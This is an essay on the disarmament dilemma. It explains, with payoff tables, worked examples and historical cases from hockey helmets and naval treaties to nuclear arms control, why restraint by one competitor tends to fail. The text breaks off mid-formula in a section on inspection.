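# The disarmament dilemma: why restraint by one competitor fails, from arms control to college sports

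## What the disarmament dilemma is

In a disarmament dilemma, competitors would all be better off if they all held back, but none of them can safely hold back alone. The usual example is two states that each buy missiles to offset the other's, and universities that outbid one another for football players face much the same problem. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) illustrated it with ice hockey in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. After a blow from a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in 1969, *Newsweek* reported why professional players still went without helmets. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity, while others thought a helmet would slow them down or feared that opponents would laugh. One unnamed player thought it foolish not to wear a helmet but did not wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league forced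 everybody to wear helmets, they all would and nobody would mind. Another Boston player, Don Awrey, vowed after seeing Green that he would wear one from then on, but Schelling notes that he did not.

If my rivals hold back, I can get ahead by racing, and if they race, holding back alone leaves me behind. Either way I seem to have reason to race, and so do they. Once we have all raced, we stand about where we started, except that we have spent the money or taken the risk. Everyone involved may understand this, but that does not help, because no one competitor can change what the others do by changing what it does itself.

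Helmets fit this description only in part. A player who thinks a helmet slows him down has a reason to leave it off whatever the others wear, but one who fears ridicule has a reason to only while most of the others play without one. Schelling never says which case describes hockey, but he observes that requiring helmets removes the stigma. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

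From the 1979–80 season, the National Hockey League required helmets for anyone who signed a first professional contract after June 1, 1979. Players who had signed earlier could opt out by signing a waiver. Only about 30 per cent of players had gone without a helmet in 1978–79, according to The Hockey News' *Helmet Holdouts*. Hockey Blog In Canada's *A No-Bucket List* (2015) records that the list of players who opted out still ran to three pages and included Guy Lafleur and Doug Wilson. Wilson had worn a helmet after some concussions but took it off as soon as he could because he thought he played better without it. The Leafs Nation's *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* quotes him among the players who resisted the change. Ten years later a handful of holdouts remained. The last of them, Craig MacTavish, played his final game without a helmet at the end of the 1996–97 season.

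Roughly seven in ten hockey players wore helmets before any rule required them to, and some of the rest did not want the rule. The story economists like to tell is therefore too simple. A column in the Taipei Times (2005), for example, says that players left to themselves "invariably" skate without helmets and then vote for a helmet rule in secret. The league's rule made the change permanent, because newcomers had no choice and the players with waivers eventually aged out of the league. The case is good evidence that people can do something they think foolish because others do it, but weaker evidence that only a rule can get them to stop.

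### The name, and a different dilemma with a similar one

The name comes from the philosopher David Gauthier's essay "War and Nuclear Deterrence". He took it to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is best for each side whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. According to an article on E-International Relations, two states are in this position when each wants to be the better armed, each is terrified of being the worse armed, and both would rather be lightly armed than heavily armed together. Gauthier described this as a conflict between action and outcome, because each state has reason to act in a way that produces a result neither wants.

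He set this apart from the dilemma of deterrence, which concerns one government and its own threat. In the example Vorobej describes in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, nation A tells nation B that it will retaliate with nuclear weapons if B attacks, hoping that B will then think an attack too dangerous. If B attacks anyway, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would only kill more people. David Lewis (1984) states the paradox in *Devil's Bargains*: it can be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to act on it. Some philosophers concluded that forming the intention must be wrong. Gauthier instead held, as MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, that if intending the act serves you best, then intending it is rational, and so is the act.

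The disarmament dilemma is separate from the question of whether to retaliate, though the two are easily confused because both concern nuclear weapons and both seem to make sensible people do terrible things. A government could settle the question of retaliation, say by making it automatic, and still be in an arms race it doesn't want. Gauthier also saw a danger in disarming because you expect the other side to disarm too. If that expectation is mistaken, the state has disarmed alone.

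### Payoffs, equilibrium and assurance

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) reprints a 1903 British army memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson advised on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson favoured building because at worst it would waste money, whereas not building could give Russia the offensive advantage.

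Nicholson was ranking payoffs. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one competitor, though often only the order of the payoffs matters. If the Russians reasoned as he did, both countries would build, and neither could then gain by stopping on its own. A set of choices with that property is an equilibrium. Schelling thought the whole fascination of the prisoner's dilemma was that its equilibrium is "inefficient", meaning that everybody could do better if everybody chose differently. Jervis noticed that Nicholson's memorandum left out the fourth possibility, that neither side would build.

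That fourth possibility is mutual restraint. Restraint here means giving up or limiting something that would help in the competition, such as a railway, a warhead or a payroll. It is unilateral when the others have made no binding promise to do the same. Assurance is good reason to believe that rivals are restraining themselves and will continue to. Verification is how each side checks. Schelling touches on why checking matters in a footnote about guns. Someone may prefer to carry a weapon if everybody else does and to go unarmed if they do not, but if weapons are concealed he cannot tell which is the case. Reliable weapons checks could then help even where nobody could ban the weapons.

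Would assurance be enough, supposing one could get it? That depends on the game. Jervis borrows a story from Rousseau in which several men hunt a stag. If all of them stay at their posts they eat well; if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes the stag best, so a hunter who is sure of his companions has no reason to leave. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or the assurance game, and in it the only obstacle is doubt. In a prisoner's dilemma that is played once, certainty that the other side will disarm is no reason to disarm, since the best outcome of all is to be the only one armed. There the parties need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty, or a contract that somebody will enforce. (There is also deadlock, in which at least one side simply prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, and then there is no bargain to be had.)

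Someone who believes that rivals are in a stag hunt will recommend inspections and candid talk, while someone who believes they are in a prisoner's dilemma will want to know who punishes cheating. The unnamed hockey player was describing a stag hunt, but Doug Wilson was not. Payoff tables make the difference exact, and they show how confident a competitor must be in its rivals before holding back is worth the risk.

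### The security dilemma

States that want only to be left alone still find it hard to trust one another. The political scientist John Herz (1950) gave the classic explanation in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack, even if none of them is greedy. They acquire power to be safe, but their power makes the others less safe, and the others prepare for the worst in turn.

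The main difference from Gauthier's dilemma is the motive for arming. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side arms partly because it would like to be the only one armed. In the security dilemma fear alone is enough, so two states that would both gladly keep things as they are can still end up arming against each other. Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British fleet, however strong, could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right about that, but the same British fleet could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade, and the Germans knew it.

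Jervis then argued that the strength of this mechanism depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether territory is easier to take or to hold. This depends partly on cost. If a state can offset a dollar's worth of its neighbour's attacking forces for less than a dollar, each reply in an arms race is smaller than the move that provoked it, and the race settles down. It also depends on timing, because when striking first gives an advantage, a crisis can lead even a peaceful government to attack. The second variable is whether offensive arms can be distinguished from defensive ones. Fixed forts, for example, protect the state behind them but can't be moved forward to attack, while heavy mobile guns can break forts open. When the difference is visible, a state can make itself safer without frightening its neighbours, and it can treat a neighbour's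 purchase of offensive weapons as a warning.

The two variables together yield four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The worst case. Peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and striking first pays. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma operates, but mildly. Most periods of history are nearest to this. |
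| **They can be told apart** | No security dilemma, though attack may still pay. Peaceful states get warning. | The safest case. Europe in the 1900s would have been here had its leaders understood their own weapons. |

Europe before the First World War appears twice because governments misjudged the balance between attack and defense. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded them that attackers win, and they planned accordingly, but trenches and machine guns then gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Competitors' beliefs about the balance therefore drive a race, and those beliefs can be badly wrong.

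The line between offensive and defensive arms is also open to dispute. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the wars, thought it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that some cases were clear even without a fine line. Jervis mostly sides with Simon, but grants that tanks, which carried the German attack of 1940, could also have stopped it if the French had kept a proper armoured reserve. The distinction seems hardly to exist in sport. Paying for a better defender hurts a team's rivals as much as paying for a better striker, because a league table records only who won, and one team's improvement always comes at the expense of another.

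### What "unilateral restraint fails" might mean

People who say that unilateral restraint fails may mean that the competitor who holds back loses, that its rivals do not follow, or that the race continues anyway. Any of these can be true without the others.

A competitor that holds back while its rival races can lose ground and still do better than it would have done by racing. In a prisoner's dilemma that is impossible by definition, so the argument is really about whether the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, Jervis recounts, its opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin that a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Its supporters thought that letting the Soviets get there first made catastrophe nearly certain. Both camps could have used the same payoff table with different numbers in it. McMahan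 (1986) lays out a more radical argument, which concludes that the United States would do better to give up nuclear weapons altogether and defend itself by other means. It rests on the premise that a policy which makes a very bad outcome less likely can be the better one even if it makes a less bad outcome somewhat more likely. On that view, a state should disarm even though it may well lose something by doing so. The premise is hard to dispute, so the disagreement is over the probabilities and over whether defeat or blackmail by a nuclear power counts as the less bad outcome.

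Rivals may not notice a competitor's restraint, or may take it for a trick or for weakness. If they are also cutting back, they may have started earlier for their own reasons. Jervis thinks a state can make cooperation more likely by making it less dangerous for the other side. By similar reasoning, some American analysts around 1960 argued that both the United States and the Soviet Union would benefit if the Soviets protected their missiles better. But Jervis also thinks a rival can demand something extra for cooperating if it believes the state has little choice but to cooperate.

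The claim people most often fail to separate out is that the race continues anyway. With two competitors, it is nearly the same as the claim that the rival does not follow, but a rival with nobody left to outbuild may slow down without meaning to reciprocate. With many competitors, the difference is clearer because one or several rivals may follow while the rest carry on. Schelling gives the example of whaling, where no number of restrained whalers will be better off for their restraint if enough ships hunt without limit.

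Each kind of evidence for these claims has limits. Theorists can use a formal model to prove that a competitor who holds back alone loses given certain payoffs, and to calculate how far the payoffs would have to shift to reverse the result, but they cannot learn from the model which payoffs two real governments face. Experimenters set the payoffs themselves and can have one player hold back every time, so they can measure both the loss and the other player's response. However, their subjects play for small sums and do not risk invasion. Statisticians can compare many pairs of rival states to see whether one side's spending tracks the other's, but two governments may cut together because both ran short of money, and may sign only the limits they would have kept to without a treaty. Historians can read the decision-makers' papers and sometimes establish that a rival saw the restraint and why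 it kept competing anyway. But they have few cases and cannot observe what would have happened without the restraint.

Sport makes up for some of this. Each season shows how the teams that spent less fared, and sports with a rule-maker able to punish cheats can be compared with sports that have none. Assurance consists of what competitors believe about one another, and surveys of athletes about doping give some evidence of those beliefs, though athletes have reasons to lie. Court records are also useful. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit competition, so a judge can strike down a pact that all the parties wanted to keep, and the seasons after such a ruling show whether the race starts again.

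## Models of a single decision to race or hold back

The simplest model of a race has two competitors who each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. Game theorists use a letter for a competitor's payoff in each of the four possible outcomes. A competitor gets R, for reward, if both hold back and P, for punishment, if both race. It gets T, for temptation, if it races alone and S, for sucker, if it holds back alone. Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and deadlock are different orderings of these four payoffs.

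### The payoff tables

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which studied games because they might apply to nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker added the prisoners to make the idea easier for psychologists. In *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the political theorist S. M. Amadae (2015) describes two partners in crime whom the police question separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both talk, each serves five. If only one talks, he goes free and the other serves ten. A prisoner who cares only about his own sentence will talk, because talking saves him a year if his partner is silent and five years if his partner talks. So both talk and serve five years each, when they could have served one each by staying silent.

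In *Game Theory*, the political scientist Frank Zagare models an arms race with the same structure. In the version below, R is 4, P is 2, S is 0 and T is 5. Each cell lists state A's payoff first and state B's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each of them 2. Zagare points out the paradox that two rational states do worse here than two irrational ones.

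A stag hunt needs only one change, which is to lower T from 5 to 3.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing against a disarmed rival now brings A less than mutual restraint. A does best by matching its rival's choice, so there are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. Amadae describes a similar prisoner, the "assurance seeker", who would stay silent if he were sure his partner would too, but confesses for fear of ten years alone in prison.

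For deadlock, take the prisoner's dilemma and swap R and P.

| Deadlock | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 4, 4 |

Racing is again dominant, but here neither state regrets the result, because a treaty that held both to restraint would cut each one's payoff from 4 to 2. One state with these preferences is enough to prevent a bargain, and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, thinks the word "cooperation" has no meaning in that case.

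### How sure a competitor must be

Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability p. In the stag hunt, A gets 4 from holding back if B also holds back and nothing if B races, so holding back is worth 4p on average. A gets 3 from racing if B holds back and 2 if B races, so racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. The two are equal when p is 2/3, so A should hold back only if it thinks the probability that B will do the same is greater than 2/3.

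With letters in place of numbers, the threshold is

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

A competitor loses P − S by holding back when its rival races, and R − T by racing when its rival holds back. The bigger the first loss is compared with the second, the more confident a competitor must be that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. If S falls from 0 to −20, because a state that disarms alone risks conquest, the threshold rises from 67 to about 96 per cent. If S instead rises to 1, because good fortifications make being outgunned less dangerous, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Jervis lists changes that make cooperation more likely, each of which lowers p*: smaller losses from being exploited, smaller gains from exploiting others, larger gains from mutual restraint and larger losses from a mutual race. A worse race makes restraint safer because a state then has less to lose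 by being the only one to stay out of it.

Suppose a state will hold back only if it sees at least a 2/3 chance that its rival will too. If it knows nothing about the rival and puts that chance at 50%, it will race. According to E-International Relations, economists call mutual restraint in a stag hunt the "payoff dominant" equilibrium because it is best for both players, and mutual racing the "risk dominant" one because players end up there when they try to limit their risk.

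In the prisoner's dilemma, no belief about what the rival will do makes holding back the better choice. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is still worth 4p, but racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Racing is ahead by 2 − p, which is 2 points if the rival is sure to race and 1 point if it is sure to hold back. The formula gives a threshold of 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

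Oye writes that only the order of the payoffs matters in a game played once. That is right for the prisoner's dilemma, where changing the size of S doesn't make restraint the better choice as long as S remains the worst outcome. It is wrong for a stag hunt between players who doubt each other, because the sizes of the payoffs determine how confident each player must be that the other will hold back before restraint is the better choice.

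### Ten colleges and one prize

Colleges choose how much to spend, not just whether to race or hold back. Economists model this as a contest, in which competitors spend to raise their chance of winning a prize and cannot recover what they spend. For example, suppose ten colleges compete for $40 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending.

If nine colleges spend $3.6 million each, the tenth does best to spend $3.6 million too. Below that level, an extra dollar of spending adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings, and above it, an extra dollar adds less. When all ten spend $3.6 million, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning $40 million. That chance is worth $4 million, so each college's expected gain after spending is $0.4 million. Together they spend $36 million to compete for $40 million.

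If one college cuts its spending to $1 million while the others stay put, its chance of winning falls from 10 per cent to about 3. It nets about $0.2 million, hardly less than before, because it saves almost as much in spending as it gives up in expected winnings. The treasurer might not mind, but the coach certainly would. Whether a college loses by holding back alone therefore depends partly on whether you count money or winning.

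Now suppose all ten agree to cap spending at $1 million. Each still has one chance in ten of winning, and each nets $3 million on average. But if one college cheats while the other nine keep to the cap, it does best to spend about $10 million. It will win more than half the time and net about $11 million, $8 million more than it would by complying. The other nine then net only about $1.1 million each. That is still better than the $0.4 million they made in the full race, but each of them would now make more by cheating too. A penalty would have to exceed $8 million to deter the first cheater, and it would have to be larger if cheaters sometimes escaped notice.

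These figures assume, among other things, that the prize stays the same however much the colleges spend. If better-paid players drew bigger audiences, the colleges would recover some of the $36 million, and a cap would be worth less to them.

### Schelling's curves and the smallest coalition that gains

With ten competitors, some can hold back together while others race. Schelling graphed this for cases where everyone is in the same position and only the number who hold back matters. The horizontal axis shows how many of the others hold back, and two curves show what you get if you race and what you get if you don't. In a many-player prisoner's dilemma, both curves rise to the right because you gain whenever somebody else holds back, and the racing curve is higher throughout.

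The left end of the racing curve shows the payoff in a general race, where nobody holds back. The restraint curve starts below that level and eventually rises above it. Schelling uses k for the number of people holding back when this happens. It is the size of the smallest coalition whose members do better by holding back together than they would in a general race, even if everybody else keeps racing. Members still do worse than the free riders outside, and any one of them would gain by leaving.

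For the ten colleges, k is three if the outsiders go on spending $3.6 million each, though three colleges that cut to $1 million do only slightly better than in the full race. But their cuts make the prize cheaper to win, so the other seven do best to raise their spending to about $4.5 million each, and the three that cut end up with only $0.15 million apiece. If the outsiders adjust like this, eight colleges must hold back before they do better than in the full race.

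Even then the remaining two would not want to join. With eight colleges at the cap, each of the two outsiders spends about $9 million and nets about $4.8 million, compared with $3 million if every college were capped. Schelling noticed that a coalition can be "too large," because if it grows much beyond k, the people left outside do so well that they have no reason to form their own. For the colleges, this is already true at k.

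How k changes as competitors are added depends on what they share. When shipowners pay for a lighthouse, the number who must contribute depends on its cost, not on how many others use the light for free. Schelling contrasts this with a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it. With 100 owners, 90 could agree to operate a third of the time, which would put 30 of their ships in the harbour at once, and the 10 who refuse would bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all of them would have to agree to this limit. Arms races look more like the harbour, because each new armed state takes away some of what the others gained by disarming.

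Let f be the share of the other players who hold back in a stag hunt with many players. With the payoffs from the tables above, holding back is worth 4f and racing is worth 2 + f. Once f passes one half, members of a coalition that holds back do better than they would if everyone raced, which is worth 2 to each player. Each member would still do better by leaving until f passes two thirds, after which outsiders do better by joining. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, holding back is still worth 4f, but racing is worth 2 + 3f. The coalition again starts to gain at one half, but its members can always do better by leaving, however large it grows.

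Schelling also saw that a prisoner's dilemma can be a stag hunt with too few players. If the payoff curves have fixed left ends and cross only at, say, the fiftieth player, a group of forty faces a prisoner's dilemma, while a group of eighty can reach a self-enforcing agreement. He asked whether the curves might also cross for nuclear weapons, with nations as the players. He thought it more likely that the danger of being armed depends on whether others can see the weapons, in which case the curves could be those of a prisoner's dilemma.

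### Three states

In August 2019 the United States withdrew from its 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union, which banned both countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. American officials blamed Russian violations. Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, thinks the real concern was China, because the treaty kept the United States from putting such missiles in Asia to offset Chinese ones. He also argues that three-way arms races exist, citing the naval competition between Britain, the United States and Japan that ended in the Washington treaty of 1922. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had argued that there are only sets of two-way races.

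His model has three states, each of which regards the other two as potential enemies. Each can arm or hold back.

| Number of states that hold back | Payoff to each that holds back | Payoff to each that arms |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | – |
| Two | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| One | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| None | – | 0 |

In this simple model, a state gets 1/3 of a unit more by arming, whatever the other two do. A state that holds back produces 2 units of benefit, such as lower tension or a smaller chance of war, which all three states share equally. It gives up 1 unit of its own to do this and gets back 2/3.

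Suppose state A announces that it will arm no matter what. B and C would each get 1/3 if both held back, but nothing if both armed. Either of them could get 2/3 by arming while the other held back, so B and C face a two-player prisoner's dilemma inside the larger one. The same is true of any other pair. That is why Zagare thinks a third state makes matters much worse.

If m states out of n hold back together, each of them gets rm/n − 1, where r is the total benefit of one state's restraint divided by its cost to that state. This is positive only when m is greater than n/r. In Zagare's example r is 2, so n/r is 1.5 and two states are enough. If r were below 1.5, no group of fewer than three could gain. If r were above 3, each state would gain by holding back on its own, and there would be no dilemma.

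Zagare takes from Norman Schofield the idea that a coalition that can gain can also grow. The three states' payoffs add up to 2 when two hold back and one arms, and to 3 when all hold back. The two that hold back could therefore offer the third 5/3 to join, more than the 4/3 it gets by arming, and still have 2/3 each, up from 1/3. Similarly, the ten colleges would have $30 million to share if all were under the cap, so the eight could guarantee the two outsiders $5 million each and keep $2.5 million apiece.

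The offer gives the outsider a reason to join, but it does not give the first two a reason to keep cooperating with each other while they make it. Zagare suggests that an outside factor, such as a shared enemy, may hold them together for a time. A single large state may also gain so much from restraint that it is willing to bear most of the burden itself. The offer also requires payoffs that can be transferred, as money can, and a state can't transfer security to its neighbour as easily.

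Zagare sees this kind of bargaining at the naval conferences between the wars. In Washington in 1921, the United States and Britain quickly agreed on a plan to limit battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3, with Japan getting the smallest share. Japan held out for 10:10:7. It gave way when the other two let it keep the newer battleship *Mutsu* and scrap the old *Settsu* instead, and promised not to fortify their bases in parts of the Pacific. At Geneva in 1927, the Americans and the British could not agree on what equality in smaller warships meant, so they never formed a coalition, and Japan stood by while they quarrelled. The conferences illustrate the theory well but are a weak test of it, because the theory doesn't predict how much the outsider will get, and almost any concession to Japan would have fitted it.

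Having more competitors helps in one way, which is that a majority can vote for restraint. Russell Hardin showed that in almost any prisoner's dilemma with three or more players, a majority prefers universal restraint to every other outcome. In Zagare's table, if one of the three states arms alone, the other two would vote to return to universal restraint, whereas a vote between two states would be tied. A sports league can hold such a vote and impose the result, as hockey did with helmets. States can vote too, but Zagare notes that a body like the United Nations may be unable to secure what the majority wants without powers of enforcement.

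### Which game fits a real race?

Two states can race to build weapons without being in a prisoner's dilemma, so a buildup is weak evidence about their payoffs. Downs and Rocke (1987) point out in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* that an arms race requires only that each side prefer racing together to holding back alone (P > S). All three of the tables above meet that condition, and the two sides don't have to be playing the same game. If A has the payoffs of deadlock and B has those of a stag hunt, A races because it wants to and B races because A does. B would gladly sign a treaty, but an outside observer couldn't tell this from the buildup alone.

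Chicken is a game that fails the condition. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves looks like a coward, but both would rather swerve than crash. The prisoner's dilemma becomes Chicken if holding back alone is worth 2 and racing together is worth 0, so a state that is certain its rival will race does better to hold back. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, set Chicken aside as too unstable to describe states that go on racing year after year. They accept that some of the games they exclude can still lead to races when one side is badly informed about the other. Their reason for excluding Chicken is a good one for a long build-up of ordinary weapons, but it is less convincing for a single very dangerous weapon, because a state might prefer its rival alone to have the weapon than for both to have it.

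The political argument has mostly been about whether the nuclear standoff was a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Amadae's chapter *Deterrence* (2015) reports that Schelling first assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted peaceful coexistence, which would suggest a stag hunt. He chose the prisoner's dilemma anyway because the stakes were so high and neither side could be certain of the other's intentions. According to the book containing the chapter, *Prisoners of Reason* (2016), he meant the model as a worst case. If mutual assured destruction, the policy under which each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, kept the peace between players in a prisoner's dilemma, it should also keep the peace between less dangerous players.

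Amadae objects that in a prisoner's dilemma each side would arm even if guaranteed that the other would not. A model meant to describe frightened states therefore gives them the preferences of states that want to dominate. Amadae thinks this made it easier to defend a search for nuclear superiority as self-defence, and that the case for mutual assured destruction was bound to fail for anyone who used this model. In 1980 Jimmy Carter, who had come into office hoping to reduce nuclear weapons, signed a directive committing the United States to being able to fight and win a prolonged nuclear war. It is hard to establish how much game theory had to do with this. Brian Auten, whom Amadae disputes, thinks Carter's advisers simply learned how the world works, and Amadae gives a large role to the doctrine of James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary.

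The threshold formula supports part of Amadae's objection. High stakes and doubt about the other side make p* very high, but they do not turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. With S at −20, a government that wanted only to be safe would still arm against a rival it thought 90 per cent likely to hold back. A prisoner's dilemma requires T to be larger than R, and fear of attack today does not raise T above R. A defender of Schelling's choice could reply that a peaceful rival may not stay peaceful, so even a government that wants only safety would feel safest as the only one armed. If that is right, the gap between the two games is smaller than Amadae believes.

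The difference between the games still matters for policy. Weapons that can survive a surprise attack are reassuring in either game. But in a stag hunt, trying to gain superiority over a rival gives the rival a good reason to race when it might have held back. According to *Prisoners of Reason*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka recommended in 1980 that the United States show by its conduct that it wanted to cooperate in avoiding nuclear war and did not have the aims the model assigned to it.

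Others think both games are too optimistic because they assume that the two sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, thinks that neither game usually fits the conflicts that scholars have tried to explain with it. Following Wagner, Oye recommends that scholars first consider deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint, as the likelier explanation when states are in conflict. If the Soviet Union and the United States both preferred racing to arms control, their arms race was not a missed opportunity for cooperation.

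This advice is risky because deadlock can explain any failed negotiation after the fact, since one can always say that one side did not want an agreement. The claim needs evidence from inside a government, and Evangelista (1990) provides some in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*. By May 1955 the Soviet Union and the United States were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Evangelista concludes from declassified American papers that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, so the game was deadlock and not a prisoner's dilemma. One of his sources was a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense to the president, much of which the Reagan administration had refused to declassify in 1982. The government released it in full only in 1989, after Evangelista asked.

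He also doubts that a government is a single player with one set of payoffs. Officials and interest groups inside it push for or against arms, and which of them prevail affects what the government will accept in negotiations. A change in the balance between them could turn deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma, or the reverse, even if the other side's weapons stayed the same.

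## Models with repetition, inspection and doubt about the rival

Rivals usually meet more than once. A state that races this year must consider what its rival will do next year, and a college that breaks a spending agreement will play the same opponents next season. Scholars have therefore often modelled arms control as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the same two players.

### The detection lag

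Suppose each side holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races for good. Let δ (delta) be the weight a competitor puts on the next round relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round counts as 9 now. A government that expects to lose power soon has a low δ. The detection lag, L, is the number of rounds between a breach and its discovery.

A competitor that keeps holding back gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). One that cheats gets T for L rounds, while its rival is still holding back, and P in every round after that. Its total is

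[T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L] / (1 − δ).

Cheating doesn't pay as long as R is at least as large as the part in square brackets, which is the case when

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

T − R is the cheater's gain in each round before discovery, and T − P is how far its payoff drops when the rival finds out. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 4, P = 2), the right-hand side is 1/3.

| Detection lag in rounds | Least δ at which restraint holds |
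|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

So a competitor with a δ of 0.9 will keep an agreement even if a breach would take ten rounds to surface, while one with a δ of 0.5 will keep it only if a breach would surface after one. The ten colleges need a higher δ for the same delay. A college that cheats on the $1 million cap nets about $11 million, compared with $3 million if it complies and $0.4 million in the full race. It will therefore comply only if its δ is at least 0.76 when discovery takes one season, or 0.91 when it takes three.

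S, the payoff for holding back alone, does not appear in the formula because it does not affect the cheater's temptation, but it does affect whether anyone will risk holding back first. Racing for ever is still an equilibrium, because nobody gains by holding back against a rival who will always race. Repetition therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where each side's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will hold back. With δ at 0.9 and a detection lag of one round, a state does better to start by holding back if it sees more than about a 10 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. With a lag of three rounds, the threshold rises to about 31 per cent, because a determined racer could exploit the state for three rounds before being detected.

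All of this assumes that cheating is always discovered eventually and that there are no false alarms. A state that wrongly believes its rival has cheated will end a bargain that both were keeping.

### Breakout

The formula also assumes that a cheater, once discovered, gets P, the payoff of an ordinary race between equals. This understates the cheater's payoff if it has used its head start to get something the victim can't match. Let W be what the cheater gets per round after discovery. The condition becomes δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − W). If W is 3, the right-hand side rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If W is 4, the same as R, it reaches 1, and no δ below 1 satisfies the condition. A cheater that does at least as well after discovery as under the agreement will cheat however patient it is, even if the lag is cut from three rounds to one. Such a breach is a breakout. For example, a state that secretly built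 the only nuclear weapons in a disarmed world would have little to fear from a rival that began its own programme the following year.

In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) objects that breakout is possible because weapons accumulate and their owner can use them, and that a repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out both facts. In his model, two states decide in each period whether to build one more unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender, so a larger m favours defence more.

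If the two states are patient enough and value conquest enough, they build up to the first level at which neither could win by adding one unit while the other stood still. When m is 3, each builds one unit and stops, because a second would give it only a two-to-one advantage. When m is 1.5 they stop at three units each, and when m is 1.1 they stop at eleven. The level is higher if detection is slow. If a state could add three units before its rival reacted, then with m at 1.5 neither would be safe until both had seven. In an extended version of the model, the states may also fight at the outset because building up to a stable level would cost too much.

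Holding back alone is most dangerous when neither state has any arms. If one state builds in the first period and the other does not, the builder attacks and wins. Later in the race, a state that falls one unit behind can usually recover. Suppose m is 1.5 and one state has five units and the other four. The leader can't win yet, but it could with a sixth unit. If the leader were sure to build, the other state would build too, and the leader would have wasted its money. If the leader were sure not to build, the other state could save its money, but then building would be worthwhile for the leader. So each state builds with some probability. When weapons are cheap, the state that is behind almost certainly builds, the leader almost certainly doesn't, and they return to equality. On Fearon's assumptions, the claim that whoever holds back alone loses is true at the start of a race and much weaker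 in the middle.

### Inspection

Rivals can shorten a long detection lag by letting each other inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom do this, given that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on militaries in 2016. They think the usual explanation, that each state fears the others will cheat in secret, can't be the whole answer, because a state can always prove that it is not arming by opening its territory to inspectors.

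In their model, state A worries that state B will arm. B can stay closed, which leaves A to rely on its spies and satellites, or it can open itself to inspection. Arming costs B an amount k in each round and succeeds with probability λ (lambda). Under a deal, A gives B better terms on whatever they are disputing, and takes them back if it catches B arming. B keeps to the deal when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ δλG − k,

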